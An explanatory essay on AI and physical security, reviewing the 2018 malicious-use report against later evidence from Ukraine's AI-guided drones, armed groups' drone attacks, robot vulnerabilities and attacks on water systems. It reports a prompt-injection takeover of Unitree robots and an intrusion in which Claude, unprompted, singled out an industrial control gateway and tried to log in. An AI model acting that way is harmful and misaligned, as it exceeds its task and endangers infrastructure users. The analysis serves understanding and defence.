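# How AI changes physical security threats: drones, autonomous weapons and hacked machines

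## What the 2018 report said about physical attacks

Physical security means protecting people, buildings and machines from injury and damage. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects it in two ways. Software that recognises objects and steers vehicles can make weapons easier to use or let them work without a human operator. Software also runs cars, robots and power stations, and attackers can cause harm by taking over these machines or feeding them misleading inputs.

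*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018), an early report by 26 authors, examined how people might use AI to do deliberate harm and what could prevent it. On physical attacks, it argued, roughly, that AI would let fewer people do more damage from further away.

The report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it, and specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism took part. According to Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, the authors came from 14 institutions, including OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

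The 2018 report covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, meaning by early 2023. The University of Cambridge's launch announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, referred more loosely to "the next decade". The report also left out accidents and dangers that arise with no malicious party, such as a conflict that escalates because autonomous weapons act too fast. It therefore dealt mainly with attackers and victims, and much less with how AI changes a war between two armies.

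Within that scope, they sorted threats into three domains. Digital security concerns attacks on computer systems and data, physical security concerns attacks on people and physical infrastructure, and political security concerns a society's ability to hold free and truthful public debate. The domains overlap. For example, a hacker who makes a car crash commits both a digital and a physical attack.

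Later surveys differ in how much of this scheme they keep. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants (2024)* keeps all three domains and separates the use of AI to do harm from the exploitation of AI systems themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts malicious use under four headings (AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks) and has none for drones. It covers general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, which partly explains the difference.

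### Terms

A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, whether a person or software flies it. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate through software, so a group in which each drone has its own pilot is not a swarm. A cyber-physical system is a machine or facility that software controls, such as a car, a robot or a power station.

The term "autonomous weapon" is contested. It ordinarily means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, covers weapons "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This definition applies even if a person has set the parameters of the target beforehand. Sari (2026) compares other official definitions, which are also based on selecting and engaging targets.

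In September 2026 the group's chair explained how to read a later version of the wording. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon still meets the definition if the attackers name only a category of targets and the system picks which objects within it to strike. The chair contrasted this with a group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as one particular formation. The distinction matters for drones because steering to a vehicle that a soldier has already chosen is a much smaller step for a machine than searching for vehicles itself. It is unclear how far states agree on the wording. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?".

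### From six properties to three effects

Brundage and colleagues started from six properties of AI in general and derived from them three effects on threats of every kind: existing threats expand, new ones appear, and the typical character of attacks changes.

| Property | Meaning | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dual use | The same software serves peaceful and harmful ends | Existing threats expand |
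| Efficiency and scalability | A trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and extra copies or computing power multiply the output | Existing threats expand; attacks become more effective and more finely targeted |
| Performance beyond human level | Human skill is no ceiling, as chess and Go have shown | New threats appear; attacks become more effective |
| Anonymity and psychological distance | The attacker need not be present or look at the victim | Existing threats expand; attacks become harder to trace |
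| Rapid diffusion | Other people can reproduce new algorithms in days or weeks | Existing threats expand |
| New vulnerabilities | AI systems fail in ways that people do not | New threats appear; attacks on AI systems become more common |

The 2018 report argues that AI can expand the threat of physical attacks in three ways. If a system does cheaply what used to take skilled labour, more people can afford to carry out an attack. If the system also scales, those who could already attack can do so more often. And when each attack costs less, more targets become worth attacking. The technology is dual-use, since a drone that can deliver parcels by itself needs much the same abilities as one that can deliver explosives, and it diffuses readily because most of the relevant software is easy to get.

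The 2018 report illustrates its argument about scaling up attacks with spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to one victim, and extends the reasoning to physical attacks in a single sentence. The analogy is weaker than this suggests, because another copy of an email costs almost nothing, while using another copy of a flight program requires another drone and payload. The report does acknowledge that hardware can be expensive for attackers and that they must also obtain explosives, which developed countries restrict.

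AI could also expand the threat psychologically, because people may be more willing to attack if they expect to stay unidentified and never see the victim. As evidence, the report cites military drone operators, who frequently develop post-traumatic stress even though they sit far from the battlefield. These operators still have to watch their targets and pull the trigger, and the report reasons that removing those two tasks would also remove a restraint on violence. This is an inference about people who have not yet been studied, and the report presents it as no more than plausible.

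New threats come from two properties of AI that have no human counterpart. Software can choose the flight path of every drone in a large swarm, which no team of people could do. Autonomous machines can also operate where an attacker cannot send commands, such as under water or in an area with jamming (blocking the radio link or satellite navigation that a drone depends on).

Attackers can also exploit vulnerabilities in AI systems to harm the people who rely on them. An adversarial example is an input altered to make an AI system misread it, such as a stop sign with a few changed pixels that a driverless car takes for something else. If many robots run the same software or depend on one server, a single attack could make all of them fail at once. In the worst case that Brundage and colleagues describe, someone attacks a server that directs autonomous weapons, and the weapons might then fire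 on their own side or on civilians.

According to the 2018 report, AI could change the character of attacks by weakening an old trade-off. Attackers have usually had to choose between reaching many victims and selecting them carefully, but automation makes careful selection much easier. For example, an attacker could use a drone swarm with facial recognition to kill particular people in a crowd, instead of a cruder form of violence.

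### Five kinds of physical attack

Applied to the physical world, this gives five kinds of attack. In one, terrorists could repurpose commercial systems, for instance by using drones or driverless cars to deliver explosives or cause crashes. This is the least technically demanding of the five because it relies on dual use and diffusion, so the attacker can use a product that already works.

Automation could also let people with little skill carry out attacks that normally require a lot of it. The report's example is a long-range rifle that aims itself. Such a weapon supplies expertise the attacker lacks, and it doesn't need to be fully autonomous to do so.

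Autonomy can also increase the scale of an attack by letting one person launch many armed drones. The number of pilots limits an attack with piloted drones. Software removes that limit, though the attacker still has to pay for the drones. In a swarming attack, the machines also cooperate "at machine speed" to watch large areas and strike together. A hundred drones that each fly to a separate target would give one person greater scale without forming a swarm, so evidence of greater scale is not evidence of swarming.

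Finally, attackers could be further from their attacks in both time and distance. A machine that acts on its own can strike long after its owner has left, or where no radio signal reaches.

Brundage and colleagues illustrate the physical domain with a scenario that combines several of these. It is written as an interim report on a bombing at a ministry in Berlin. A "SweepBot", a commercial cleaning robot of the same brand the ministry uses, enters the underground car park at night, follows two of the ministry's own robots into a service lift and parks among them. On the day of the attack it cleans like the others until it visually detects the finance minister. It then drives up to her, and a hidden bomb kills her and wounds members of staff. The investigators trace the robot to an office supply store in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash. Shops in the Berlin area sell several hundred of the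 model every week, and the investigators have no further leads.

Almost everything the robot does before the explosion is what a good cleaning robot should do: find its way around a building, work alongside other machines and tell people apart. These abilities are a clear example of dual use. The attack is also precisely targeted, and the attacker is nowhere near when it happens. The buyer could not be identified, but that was due more to the cash sale than to AI. Cussins concluded from the story that requiring owners to register robots might be useful.

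OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), a summary by some of the co-authors, describes the scenario as "hacking a cleaning robot". In the scenario, however, the attacker buys the robot and sneaks it in. This small error affects the remedy, because better software security can keep a hacker out of someone else's machine but does much less against an attacker who owns the machine.

### The claims that events can test

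The report said its scenarios were not "definitive forecasts". Some might not be technically possible within five years, and others might be possible but never happen. It acknowledged many disagreements among its authors and noted that much of robotics had advanced far less than image recognition over the previous decade. The Cambridge announcement left out most of these caveats and referred to "turning commercial drones into face-targeting missiles".

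Brundage and colleagues wrote that the threat of precise attacks from a long distance, once limited to countries with cruise missiles, "exists independently of AI", although AI could magnify it. In 2018 people steered most robots, and Islamic State and Hamas had already carried out drone attacks without automation. Owners in the United States had registered more than 670,000 drones with the aviation regulator in 2016 and 2017. A rise in drone attacks since 2018 is therefore weak support for their argument unless software did something in those attacks that a pilot could not have done, or could not have done as cheaply. Even that distinction is hard to draw, because drones could already stabilise themselves by 2018, which made them far easier to fly.

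With that said, some of their claims are definite enough to check.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the gap between the ability to attack and the ability to defend would grow in the near term. Attackers could use hardware and software that were spreading everywhere, while defences were expensive, incomplete and often needed staff. Online, a company like Google can protect many people with one spam filter, but no comparable defence protects a whole country from physical attacks, which can happen anywhere. The report pointed to the cost-exchange ratio as a measure, which is what the defender spends to stop one attack divided by what the attacker spends to launch it. It gave no figure for this ratio and no date by which the gap should close, so the prediction is easier to confirm than to refute.

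The report also said that a "moderately talented attacker" in 2018 already faced few obstacles to causing large amounts of physical harm, either by using AI or by subverting AI-run systems. If that was right, and if people with the motive exist, such attacks should be fairly common by now.

The report predicted that defenders would protect "hard targets", such as airports and military bases, but leave "soft targets", such as crowded public places, exposed. Poorer regions would be even more exposed. By the same reasoning, the most catastrophic attacks, such as those on facilities that hold weapons of mass destruction, are the least likely, because the organisations with the most to lose buy protection first. Armies and police would keep their overall advantage. The report expressed more concern about small groups and lone individuals, whose aims are hard to anticipate.

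The 2018 report's last prediction was that a strong international ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely in the near term because key states opposed one, though weaker norms were plausible. The prediction about a ban has held. UN talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The report added that arms control was in any case "unlikely to stop motivated non-state actors", meaning armed groups, gangs and individuals outside a state's forces.

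The International Committee of the Red Cross raises a similar worry, with a different emphasis, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The paper warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people could spread to non-state armed groups and be used for criminal or terrorist purposes, and gives this as one reason to prohibit them. The two positions are compatible. A treaty would not bind terrorists and would do little about converted commercial drones, but if it kept states from building autonomous weapons in quantity, there would be fewer of them to steal, buy or copy.

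## AI guidance and swarms in the Ukraine war

Armies in Ukraine adopted automation because jamming kept cutting pilots off from their drones, whereas Brundage and colleagues saw it chiefly as a way for a few people to attack more often. The weapon is usually an FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies using video from its camera and often crashes into the target as a flying bomb. The video and the steering commands both travel by radio. A jammer drowns out those signals, so the pilot can neither see nor steer.

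The fullest public account is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Frontline operators told Bondar that missions with small FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50%. Jamming, including from Ukraine's own jammers, causes some of the failures. Hills and buildings also block the signal, the link can lag by two or three seconds, and moving vehicles are hard to hit. Most of these problems are worst in the last stretch of the flight, so software is already useful even if it can fly only that stretch.

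Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam and lets the pilot see and steer until impact. According to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), these made up 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's in April 2026. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reported in September that they made up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. So jamming made autonomy attractive but not essential. Unlike a cable, though, guidance software also makes a poor pilot more effective.

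### What the software does and what people still decide

Ukrainian sources often call any uncrewed machine "autonomous", according to CSIS, so it helps to take the functions one at a time.

Navigation is the least controversial use of AI in drones. Drones normally find their position from satellite signals, which both sides jam. A drone with a camera can instead compare the ground below it with satellite images and terrain data that its crew loaded before launch. People still choose the target and plan the route. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, described minute-by-minute mission plans of 15 to 20 pages. The Lyutyi flies parts of the route by itself, but a person mostly steers the final approach. Camera navigation fails when the camera sees too few visual features, and the ground offers fewer of them from higher up. For this reason, the American manufacturer Skydio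 found that its version at first worked only below 30 metres. It later raised the limit to 300 metres.

Target recognition software detects an object of interest in the image, classifies it (as a vehicle, a person or a building, for example) and then tracks it from frame to frame. Developers train small neural networks for this on labelled combat footage. The networks' range has grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. Usually the software only proposes targets and the operator confirms which are real, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026).

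Inflatable tanks, dummy artillery, camouflage, fog, snow, darkness and dense towns all confuse the software. The CSIS study lists decoys among the most pressing problems, but also says AI can detect decoys that fool the human eye. Both can be true, since a network may learn to spot one kind of decoy and then miss a new one. Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models for this reason, and the defence ministry tests models on separate images that include tanks under nets and in bushes.

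People are harder to classify than tanks because a human outline does not show whether someone is a soldier, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. ZIR, a Ukrainian product that CSIS examined, has categories for both infantry and civilian cars, so a classification error could make a civilian a target. The study gives no error rates for these categories.

Terminal guidance begins once the pilot marks a target on the screen. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone into it. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar said this covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres. The pilot can still make small corrections while the radio link holds. If the link is lost, the drone continues its attack, and the pilot presumably cannot call it off when a civilian walks into view. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting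 Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex credited the software with a hit on what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and thought he would probably have missed without it.

Soldiers can learn to use these functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. One manufacturer's guidance module costs $50 to $100. This guidance closely resembles the self-aiming rifle in the 2018 report, and it is probably the clearest success among that report's predictions about physical attacks. However, the users are soldiers supplied by an army.

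In the last function, the drone selects its own target. People decide only where to send it and what kinds of object it should attack. The software can make the same mistakes as before, but nobody looks at the image before the strike. In March 2025 CSIS found no such autonomy on the battlefield. By October 2025 Ukrainian forces had intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that selects its own targets, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. A single drone model can be used for either this or terminal guidance. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses the Bumblebee, an American-made drone that works with or without a pilot, as LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports. Whether it counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how its crew uses it.

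### What the hit rates mean

The best-known figure in this debate is CSIS's estimate that autonomous navigation in the final approach raises a strike's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate is based on interviews in which several people from different military units and companies agreed on the numbers. Some of those companies sell the software, and nobody ran a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without it.

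"Success" is a loose term here too. Operators count a strike that lands within a "reasonable radius", meaning that the drone probably hits the tank or trench but not necessarily a spot where it does serious damage. And the comparison is with an average pilot. Against the 30 to 50% that highly skilled pilots manage, the gain is roughly 1.4-fold to 2.7-fold. (CSIS's own summary, "three to four times more likely", fits only the top of the range for ordinary pilots. Going from 15% to 75% would be a fivefold gain.)

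Still, a change of this size greatly affects how many drones an attack needs. If each drone hits with probability *p*, an attacker needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit, and the chance of at least one hit from *n* drones is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Who steers the last stretch | Chance of a hit per drone | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
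| Typical pilot | 15% | 6.7 | 15 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 40% | 2.5 | 5 |
| Software | 75% | 1.3 | 2 |

The averages roughly match the accounts of CSIS's interviewees, who said they now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The formulas assume that the drones succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. Fifteen piloted drones may all meet the same jammer. Two guided drones run the same software, and if it mistakes a dummy for a tank once, it will probably do so again. If both always succeeded or failed together, sending the second drone would leave the chance of a hit at 75% instead of raising it to 94%. Brundage and colleagues similarly warned that robots with identical software could all fail at once.

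In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Bondar cautioned that the true number of AI-enhanced drones might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, Breaking Defense reported.

There seems to be no public figure for the overall share of Ukrainian drones that use AI guidance in 2026, but it has clearly grown. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range drones, which attack supply convoys well behind the front, to 2026. In July, Germany agreed to pay for 50,000 FPV drones with autonomous targeting software (Chiu, 2026, *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine*). The most specific evidence is about one model, the Hornet. A defence source said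 that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). If this single source is right, Ukraine used as many Hornets in one summer as the total number of AI drones that CSIS reported were purchased in 2024.

Newer hit rates are just as scarce. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, each confirmed on video (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*), but a hit rate can't be calculated without the number of launches. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (quoted in Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes drones of every kind, and a pilot may have flown most of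 them all the way to the target.

The software's contribution is also easy to overstate. An analyst in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes Ukraine's recent improvement partly to better use of drones but much more to combining them well with infantry and artillery.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Seven weeks later, the New York Times reported that the drone responsible had chosen its own target. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

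Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the independent Russian news outlet's summary of the investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniya drones that had struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the computer from the attack were not encrypted, so the investigators could see stored terrain images and code that showed what kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

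From this they reconstructed the attack. Operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, where the software was meant to choose a final target, apparently propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

The hardware is the best-supported part of this account. Reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the product was its own. But the photographs do not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and they cannot show what the computers did in flight. Everything about the software comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have the wreckage but belong to one side of the war.

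The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence that it selected a target, because a drone that flies to a fixed point on a stored map doesn't need an antenna either. The case that it selected a target depends on the code. The claim that this code was running on 6 July and had selected a tank before the crash is still an inference.

The label "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) is stronger than the facts require. People chose the petrol station, and the software, at most, chose an object within it. The drone may well count as an autonomous weapon on the reading that the chair of the UN expert group gave in September 2026, since the attackers specified a category of object and left the machine to choose one. Even so, this is far from a drone that roams a city looking for victims. The three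 people also seem to have died because the drone steered badly, and there is no sign that the software mistook them for anything. A piloted drone aimed at the same petrol station could easily have killed them too.

According to activists cited in the Associated Press's November 2026 report on the UN talks, drones able to strike independently have appeared in "some select instances" but not in a widespread rollout. The activists want a treaty, so they have little reason to understate the problem. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) agrees that such weapons do not yet dominate the battlefield, but considers it plausible that there will be hundreds or thousands of them within a few years. Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are also testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, and Meduza notes that the tests have caused no known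 deaths.

Public evidence does not settle whether the Hornet routinely strikes without human approval. Rozouvan describes its system as capable of autonomous detection, tracking and engagement. If crews routinely let it work alone, independent strikes are already common. Given what the activists and McAuliffe describe, it seems more likely that an operator confirms each target, as StrategyPage describes for Ukraine's AI drones. In that case, the thousands of Hornet attacks are terminal guidance used on a large scale.

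### Many drones, few swarms

The 2018 report predicted that software would let one person launch many drones and let those drones cooperate. The war has involved huge numbers of drones but only a little cooperation between them. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS found that people operated all the machines remotely. The six drones at Zaporizhzhia flew together, but they don't look like a swarm either, because none of them was transmitting and so they could not have coordinated by radio on the way.

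Operation Spiderweb is another attack that people sometimes credit to AI. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from inside Russia at military aircraft on their bases. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal. By that account, the software was a backup for the pilot. It may have saved some attacks, but the account does not establish how many, or whether a pilot had marked the aircraft before the link dropped. The operation could reach so far because people had got the drones into Russia. At the time, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale.

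Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian forces have flown more than a hundred combat missions with swarm software from the company Swarmer. The software lets a group of drones coordinate with each other to determine which one strikes first. This goes beyond what CSIS found in March 2025, when Ukraine had only small experiments. *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) also lists swarming among the methods Ukraine used to retake territory in 2026.

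The number of missions does not show how many drones flew in each or whether a person authorised every strike, and both matter a lot. Having one operator control three cooperating drones frees two pilots for other work, which is useful to an army short of people. Brundage and colleagues worried about a single operator controlling a hundred, but there is no good public evidence that anyone has done this in Ukraine. A hundred or so missions is also few compared with some 820,000 successful strikes in a single year. Ukraine made those strikes mostly by building millions of cheap drones and finding people to fly them.

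## Small attackers, hacked machines and the defences against them

Non-state actors have mostly relied on cheap drones and human pilots too. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, flew Iranian-made drones over Israel to gather intelligence as early as 2004. Islamic State showed how much a group could do with drones from a shop, according to *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief by Paterson and Khalil (2026) from Australia's Lowy Institute. Its fighters used them to scout a Syrian air base before capturing it in 2014, and also to direct artillery and drop grenades. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and some of them delayed the Israeli response by striking surveillance equipment. The brief describes no use of AI guidance in these attacks.

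The conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED counted 469 non-state armed groups that had attacked with drones at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). A gang that dropped one grenade counts the same as Hamas in this total. More than 90% of these groups' drone attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

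Colombia is an example of how fast drone attacks can spread. According to the Guardian, ACLED recorded 38 attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. The 2025 figures differ by more than a factor of two, presumably because the two sources count different things, but both show a steep rise. The rise continued into 2026, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Drone attacks by Colombian armed groups more than double in early 2026* (2026).

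GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) reports that the Jalisco and Sinaloa cartels in Mexico first used drones for smuggling and surveillance and now routinely use them to attack rivals, police and civilians. Cartel members learn tactics from footage of the war in Ukraine, and some may have sought combat experience there.

The most detailed recent record of drone incidents involving armed groups covers the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and neighbouring countries. In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) analysed 245 such incidents between September 2023 and July 2026. In the largest, on 11 March 2026, the Azawad Liberation Front sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport in Mali. A Russian air-defence system stopped most of the first wave but failed against the second. News reports called the attack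 a swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes also use the word, but they point out that the attack doesn't meet NATO's or the US Department of Homeland Security's definition, both of which require the drones to be autonomous and to communicate in flight.

### Did any of them use AI?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of a non-state actor attacking with a drone that AI guided to its target.

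The Sahel data suggest that people flew the drones. Lyammouri and Milnes graded the operators' skill and found that the share with only basic skills fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. The pilot's skill would matter much less if software were doing the aiming. Their modelling also suggests that these groups are now limited by how many drones they have.

Lyammouri comes closest to claiming that AI guides the groups' drones. In Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, a repost of an Al Jazeera article, he says that offline AI tools can help drones avoid detection and jamming. The article's example of such a tool is Mistral, a rival to ChatGPT. A language model can answer a technician's questions, but that is very different from steering a drone. A few months later, he and Milnes did not include AI guidance in their list of the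 groups' new capabilities.

Terrorists do use AI for other things. A report by the UN Secretary-General in July 2026 called AI use a recurring feature of terrorist activity, and investigators have found terrorists using it to select targets and evade the police, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026). These are all planning tasks, which a chatbot can help with.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* offers the plausible explanation that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology because a failed attack can expose the whole group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the last decade. Paterson and Khalil add that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced programming, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test it.

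However, a group that can buy a finished product needs none of these. Terminal guidance modules in Ukraine cost as little as $50, and a group could already have used one without anyone noticing. Investigators learned how the Zaporizhzhia drone worked only because they had the wreckage and could read its computer. A similar examination seems very unlikely after a cartel attack in rural Mexico. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore decent evidence that AI guidance is not yet common among these groups, but it does little to rule out that some have tried it.

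Outside war zones, most known plots to attack with drones have failed. In 2024 US authorities stopped a teenager who planned to attack the Phoenix Pride parade with an explosive drone, and a man who planned to destroy a Nashville power station with one. In October 2025 Belgian police foiled a plot against elected officials. Most drone plots by lone attackers have failed, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, although more people now seem to want to try.

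This counts against the claim in the 2018 report that a "moderately talented attacker" faced few obstacles to causing large amounts of physical harm. The claim seems much more plausible in Colombia and the Sahel, where armed groups have explosives, territory and time to practise. But these groups are organisations with drone units, and the report's main concern was small groups and individuals.

### Attacks on robots and water systems

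Attackers can also make someone else's machine dangerous. Brundage and colleagues described three ways to do this: ordinary hacking, adversarial examples, and exploiting a single fault that many identical machines share.

Ordinary hacking has already reached physical infrastructure. In July 2026 attackers knocked out industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment such as pumps, at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (Stanciuc, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*). The same wave hit systems in six other states, according to *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states* (Shea, 2026). Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, but an official there said that all of them were operating safely (AP, 2026, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*), so breaking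 into a water system does not necessarily harm the people who drink from it. The American cyber-defence agency, CISA, responded by telling utilities to take the controllers off the internet, which is old advice unrelated to AI.

There is no comparable incident involving adversarial examples. In the closest recent demonstration, presented to the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, researchers took full control of a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. They did this partly through "prompt injection", which means giving an AI system text that it wrongly treats as an instruction. In a robot that takes spoken or written orders, prompt injection may be a more serious weakness than adversarial examples, because the attacker can choose what the robot does next rather than only make it misread something, such as an altered stop sign. The researchers attacked robots to expose their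 flaws, and nobody was hurt.

The closest thing to an adversarial example in war is the inflatable tank. It can fool target recognition software without anyone having studied the neural network, which may be one reason why carefully designed adversarial examples have remained mostly a research subject.

Unitree's robots are also the best example of a shared fault. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of four models, two four-legged and two humanoid. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby (IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*). The models share the flaw because they share firmware, the software built into the machine, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*). The researchers who spoke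 to the CCC found a different flaw, in Unitree's cloud service, that let them take over any G1 humanoid connected to the internet.

Brundage and colleagues predicted something very close to this, but so far it has only been demonstrated, and the published proof of concept only restarts the robot. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes. Makris was particularly worried that a British police force was testing one of the affected models, and said the force had ignored his attempts to warn it.

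### AI as the hacker

Adversarial examples and attacks on AI-run robots target the AI system. In 2026, officials instead reported that attackers were using AI to break into industrial machines that contain no AI. The 2018 report expected AI to help hackers, but discussed this under digital security.

The main official finding is in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. It warns that attackers are using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of industrial controllers, in sectors that include energy, water and chemicals. The agencies believe the attackers are probably still exploring these systems and preparing to disrupt them later. They also judge that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time that such attacks require, though they give no measurement of this, and the weaknesses involved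 were already public. The mechanism is still the one in the 2018 argument, in which software cheaply does work that used to require a specialist.

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into a water utility in Mexico and used commercial AI tools, mainly Anthropic's Claude, for large parts of the operation, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). Without being told to look for industrial control systems, Claude identified a gateway to them as a valuable target and tried unsuccessfully to log in. Dragos, the security company that investigated, found no evidence that the attacker had compromised the control systems, and concluded that the AI had sped up known methods but invented no new ones (WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*).

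Claude's failure here is only moderately reassuring. The login blocked it, and would have blocked a person too. But an attacker who may not have been interested in pumps or valves came close to a plant's controls because the software identified those controls. Models have also become considerably better at hacking since January.

### The seven points of control

The 2018 report listed seven places to intervene to make physical attacks harder: manufacturers, distributors, the software supply, users, governments, physical defences and the supply of explosives.

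It was most hopeful about manufacturers because there were so few of them. The Chinese company DJI had about 70% of the consumer drone market, so a rule that bound DJI would reach most consumer drones. DJI's share is still around 70%, according to Paterson and Khalil, but the company has given up its most useful control. DJI's software used to stop drones from taking off or flying in restricted areas, such as those around airports. In November 2025 DJI announced that it would replace these limits worldwide with warnings to pilots. Determined attackers could already disable the limits, so the change matters most for careless pilots and unskilled attackers. But it also shows the weakness of relying on one dominant firm, which can remove a safeguard worldwide by its own decision.

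Distributors have also faced new rules. Brundage and colleagues compared restrictions on the sale of dangerous drones to restrictions on guns, where the seller checks the buyer. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission instead restricted a manufacturer, DJI, by putting it on a list that bars the sale of its new products in the United States. This does not limit who may buy drones from other manufacturers. It also has no effect in other countries, and it may inconvenience American police and rescue services, many of which fly DJI drones.

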